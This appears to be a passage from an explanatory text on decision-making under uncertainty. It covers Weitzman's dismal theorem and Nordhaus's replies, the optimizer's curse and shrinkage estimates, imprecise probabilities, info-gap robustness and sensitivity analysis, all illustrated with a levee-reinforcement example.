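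Assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor removes the infinity. Weitzman does this, tying the floor to the amount that society would pay to reduce its risk of destruction. With η = 2, one plausible payment implies a floor of 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. A payment ten times as high implies a floor of 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth a million times as much as it is today. His "dismal theorem" is that the average grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. A Monte Carlo analysis therefore has to sample very far into the tail, and its result may depend on a floor that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman exempts cases in which prior knowledge limits the damage. A single levee is usually one of them, since a breach can destroy no more than what lies behind it.

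William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to a utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit. He also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice between the available policies. This is a strong point for anyone using an influence diagram, because the decision depends only on the differences between policies.

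Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, but called these figures extremely crude. Nordhaus objects to how Weitzman averaged the upper limits of separate studies, and uses ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. But as Weitzman had already pointed out, an upper limit on warming doesn't put an upper limit on the damage.

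Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For declines of at least 15%, he estimated a tail index of about 4.2. He concludes that with a tail index of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for Weitzman's average to be infinite. The threshold should be 3, because the average of C^(−η) is infinite whenever η is at least the tail index of 1/C. Nordhaus's formula is written for the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the tail index he estimated. For declines of more than 70%, he estimated a tail index of only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75 that he considers too small. Weitzman's risk aversion of 2 is less than half a standard error below that estimate, so the evidence against an infinite average is weaker than Nordhaus suggests.

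*Testing the dismal theorem* estimates tail indices for the damage per tonne of carbon in three climate-economy models. Two of them don't support the theorem, and the third does at low discount rates. Nordhaus suggests a more practical test that doesn't require settling whether the average is infinite. The analyst repeats the analysis while including ever rarer events. For example, if planning for the once-in-a-century earthquake means building 100 metres from a fault, the analyst adds the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. If the recommended distance levels off, the tail isn't a problem for the decision. If it keeps growing, the recommendation depends on where the analyst stops.

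### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten contractors propose levee designs that all have a true expected cost of 4.0 million euros. The authority simulates each design with 1,000 separate draws, which gives a standard error of 0.31 million. The design with the lowest estimate will appear to cost about 3.5 million, because the authority has picked the design with the luckiest draws. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of three equally good options looks better than it is by 0.85 standard errors on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. Charnes and Shenoy's multistage estimates were too high for the same reason.

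A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, doesn't need the normal distribution. Let C be the true cost of an option and Ĉ an unbiased estimate of it. If s is the option with the lowest estimate and b is the option that is truly best, then Ĉ_s ≤ Ĉ_b and C_s ≥ C_b, so

$$C_s-\hat C_s\;\ge\;C_b-\hat C_b$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. On average, then, the chosen option costs at least as much as its estimate.

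The curse weakens as the options' true values differ more, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally put the average disappointment in this case at 0.22 standard errors, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader found an error in the simulation.

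Errors that the options share bias the best estimate less than independent errors do. If two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independent errors make at least one estimate too high 75% of the time. When both estimates always err together, the best estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. This is another reason to use the same random numbers for every option.

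Fresh draws remove the part of the curse that comes from sampling, as in the oil prospector's problem. But suppose the authority used millions of draws, and the errors come from an engineer who estimated each design's breach probability separately. If these errors typically shift a design's estimated cost by 0.3 million euros, the best of the ten designs looks about 0.46 million too cheap. Fresh draws would use the same breach probabilities and reproduce the error. The authority needs new evidence about the winning design, such as a judgment from a second engineer who hasn't seen the first one's figures.

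Without new evidence, the authority can shrink each estimate towards what it would have expected beforehand. If true costs vary around a mean of C₀ with standard deviation τ, and an estimate has a standard error of σ, the adjusted cost is

$$\tilde C=w\,\hat C+(1-w)\,C_0,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose designs cost 4.0 on average, with τ = 0.3. A familiar design has an estimate of 3.4 with a standard error of 0.3, so its weight is 0.5 and its adjusted cost is 3.7. A novel design has an estimate of 3.2 with a standard error of 0.6, so its weight is only 0.2 and its adjusted cost is 3.84. The familiar design is the better choice despite its higher estimate. If both had the same standard error, shrinkage would raise both expected costs without changing the authority's choice.

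Smith and Winkler show that choosing by adjusted values removes the curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. A company that runs many similar experiments can estimate them from its own records. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested such a method at Meta, where it reduced bias more than existing methods did. An authority choosing its first levee design has no such records. A lack of data also affects the two remedies for sampled decision trees that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) cites from a 2007 paper. One is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the spread of true values from the options themselves, and the other is a bootstrap, which simulates the whole selection repeatedly to measure its bias. Both have little data to work with when there are only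 two or three options.

### What more draws can't correct

A million draws show, with little sampling error, that reinforcing the original levee without a survey saves 0.8 million euros on average. That figure assumes a probability of 0.2 that the levee is weak. If the right prior were 0.1, reinforcing would lose 1.1 million, and more draws would only make the authority more confident in the wrong choice. More draws also wouldn't reveal a missing dependence, such as the one between breach probability and damage that raised another levee's expected loss from 5 to 7. They can't include a ship hitting the levee either if the diagram has no node for that event.

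Some published results depend on doubtful assumptions. For example, Barrett's comparison of asteroid tracking with food stockpiles reverses if the highest yearly probability of nuclear war is 0.00025 instead of 0.001.

The average estimate of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more tonne, can depend heavily on the upper limit placed on the estimates. *Conceptual winsorizing* (Tol, 2025) collects 14,152 estimates from 446 papers, ranging from −$2,000 to $200 million per tonne of carbon. It compares the plain average with two averages that replace estimates above a limit with the limit itself. One limit is what each country could pay if it spent its entire income on climate policy. The other is the carbon tax that would raise as much as all the country's existing taxes.

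| Upper limit | Mean | Standard error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,434 | $7,852 | $128 |
| Entire national income | $375 | $23 | $128 |
| Existing tax revenue | $221 | $6 | $128 |

A government that can cut emissions for $300 per tonne of carbon should do so if it uses the mean with no limit or with the income limit, but not if it uses the mean with the tax limit. The income limit affects at most about 5% of the estimates, yet it lowers the mean by 85%. The small standard errors in the last two rows measure how much the estimates vary once the limit is in place, not whether the limit is right. Tol acknowledges that the tax limit is more arbitrary, since it assumes that the public sector should not grow.

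### Ranges of probabilities

People who don't trust any single prior can use a range of priors. In *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities*, de Campos and Ji (2012) let a chance node have a set of possible distributions. The diagram then represents many ordinary models with the same arrows and different numbers, and each event has a lower and an upper probability.

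If the probability that the levee is weak lies between 0.1 and 0.3, leaving it alone has an expected cost of between 2.9 and 6.7 million euros. Reinforcing it costs 4.0 million in every case. Without a survey, neither action is better across the whole range, so the authority needs a further rule. It could minimise the worst expected cost, or it could minimise the largest regret, meaning the most it could lose compared with the best action for the true probability. Reinforcing is the better choice under both rules, because its worst expected cost is 4.0 million euros, against 6.7 million for leaving the levee alone, and its largest regret is 1.1 million, against 2.7 million.

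Giving a prior as a range instead of a single number can show how little is known. A prior of 0.2 leads to the same choice whether it comes from data on a thousand similar levees or from a guess, although people would probably want to treat the two cases differently. Ranges also suit a group whose members disagree and have no accepted way to average their beliefs.

Robust decision making goes further and doesn't begin with probabilities at all. Analysts simulate each policy under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it to do acceptably in as many as possible. Kutej and Rass consider it useful when uncertainty is severe, along with info-gap theory, which measures how wrong the estimates can be before a policy fails to meet a requirement. In a simple version that Ben-Haim describes, the robustness of an option is

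$$h=\frac{C_{\max}-\hat C}{\sigma}$$

where C_max is the highest acceptable cost. Suppose one design has an estimate of 3.5 with an error of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 3.8 with an error of 0.2. If the authority can accept a cost of 4.5, the second design is more robust, with a score of 3.5 against 2. If it can accept only 3.9, the first is more robust, with 0.8 against 0.5. This avoids a prior, but the authority has to choose a limit instead.

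Decision analysts can reply that the ends of a range are judgments too. An authority that doubts a probability of 0.2 has no better reason to trust bounds of 0.1 and 0.3. Its choice also implies a view of the probability, since reinforcing without a survey lowers the expected cost only if the probability is above 0.158. Under worst-case rules, widening the range can change the choice even when the added values are very unlikely. Weitzman adds that ignorance already lowers expected utility when losses are potentially unlimited, because uncertainty about the spread of outcomes makes the tail heavier. He therefore sees less need for a separate principle of aversion to unknown probabilities.

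These replies are convincing for a single decision maker who has to act and can state a belief, but they don't help much when several parties with different priors must agree. It then makes sense to check first whether their disagreement affects the choice.

### What sensitivity analysis can settle

Sensitivity analysis changes the uncertain inputs and checks whether the best policy changes. If p is the probability that the levee is weak, the expected costs of the three serious policies are

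$$\text{leave alone: }1+19p,\qquad \text{reinforce: }4,\qquad \text{survey and follow the report: }1.5+4.3p$$

Buying the survey and following its report is best for any p between about 3% and 58%. An engineer who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 50% can therefore agree on the policy, and the authority doesn't need to average their beliefs or choose a worst case. If a survey isn't possible, the two engineers disagree about what to do, because their beliefs lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

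Changing one input at a time can give false reassurance. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the survey policy costs 3.22, which is still better than reinforcing without a survey. The same is true if p stays at 0.2 but the survey misses 40% of weak levees instead of 10%, when the policy costs 3.32. With both changes, it costs 5.14, and the authority should reinforce without a survey. Analysts should therefore change inputs together, especially those that could be wrong for the same reason.

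A range of inputs also has to be wide enough. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so a policy that works for every value in them may still fail for values outside them.

The analyst has to build a second diagram to test a missing arrow or outcome. If weak levees flood more land, for instance, the diagram needs an arrow from Condition to Breach cost. Setting the breach cost at 150 for a weak levee raises the expected cost of the survey policy from 2.36 to 2.65. The expected cost of reinforcing at once rises from 4.0 to 4.1, and that of leaving the levee alone rises from 4.8 to 6.8, so the survey is still the best choice.
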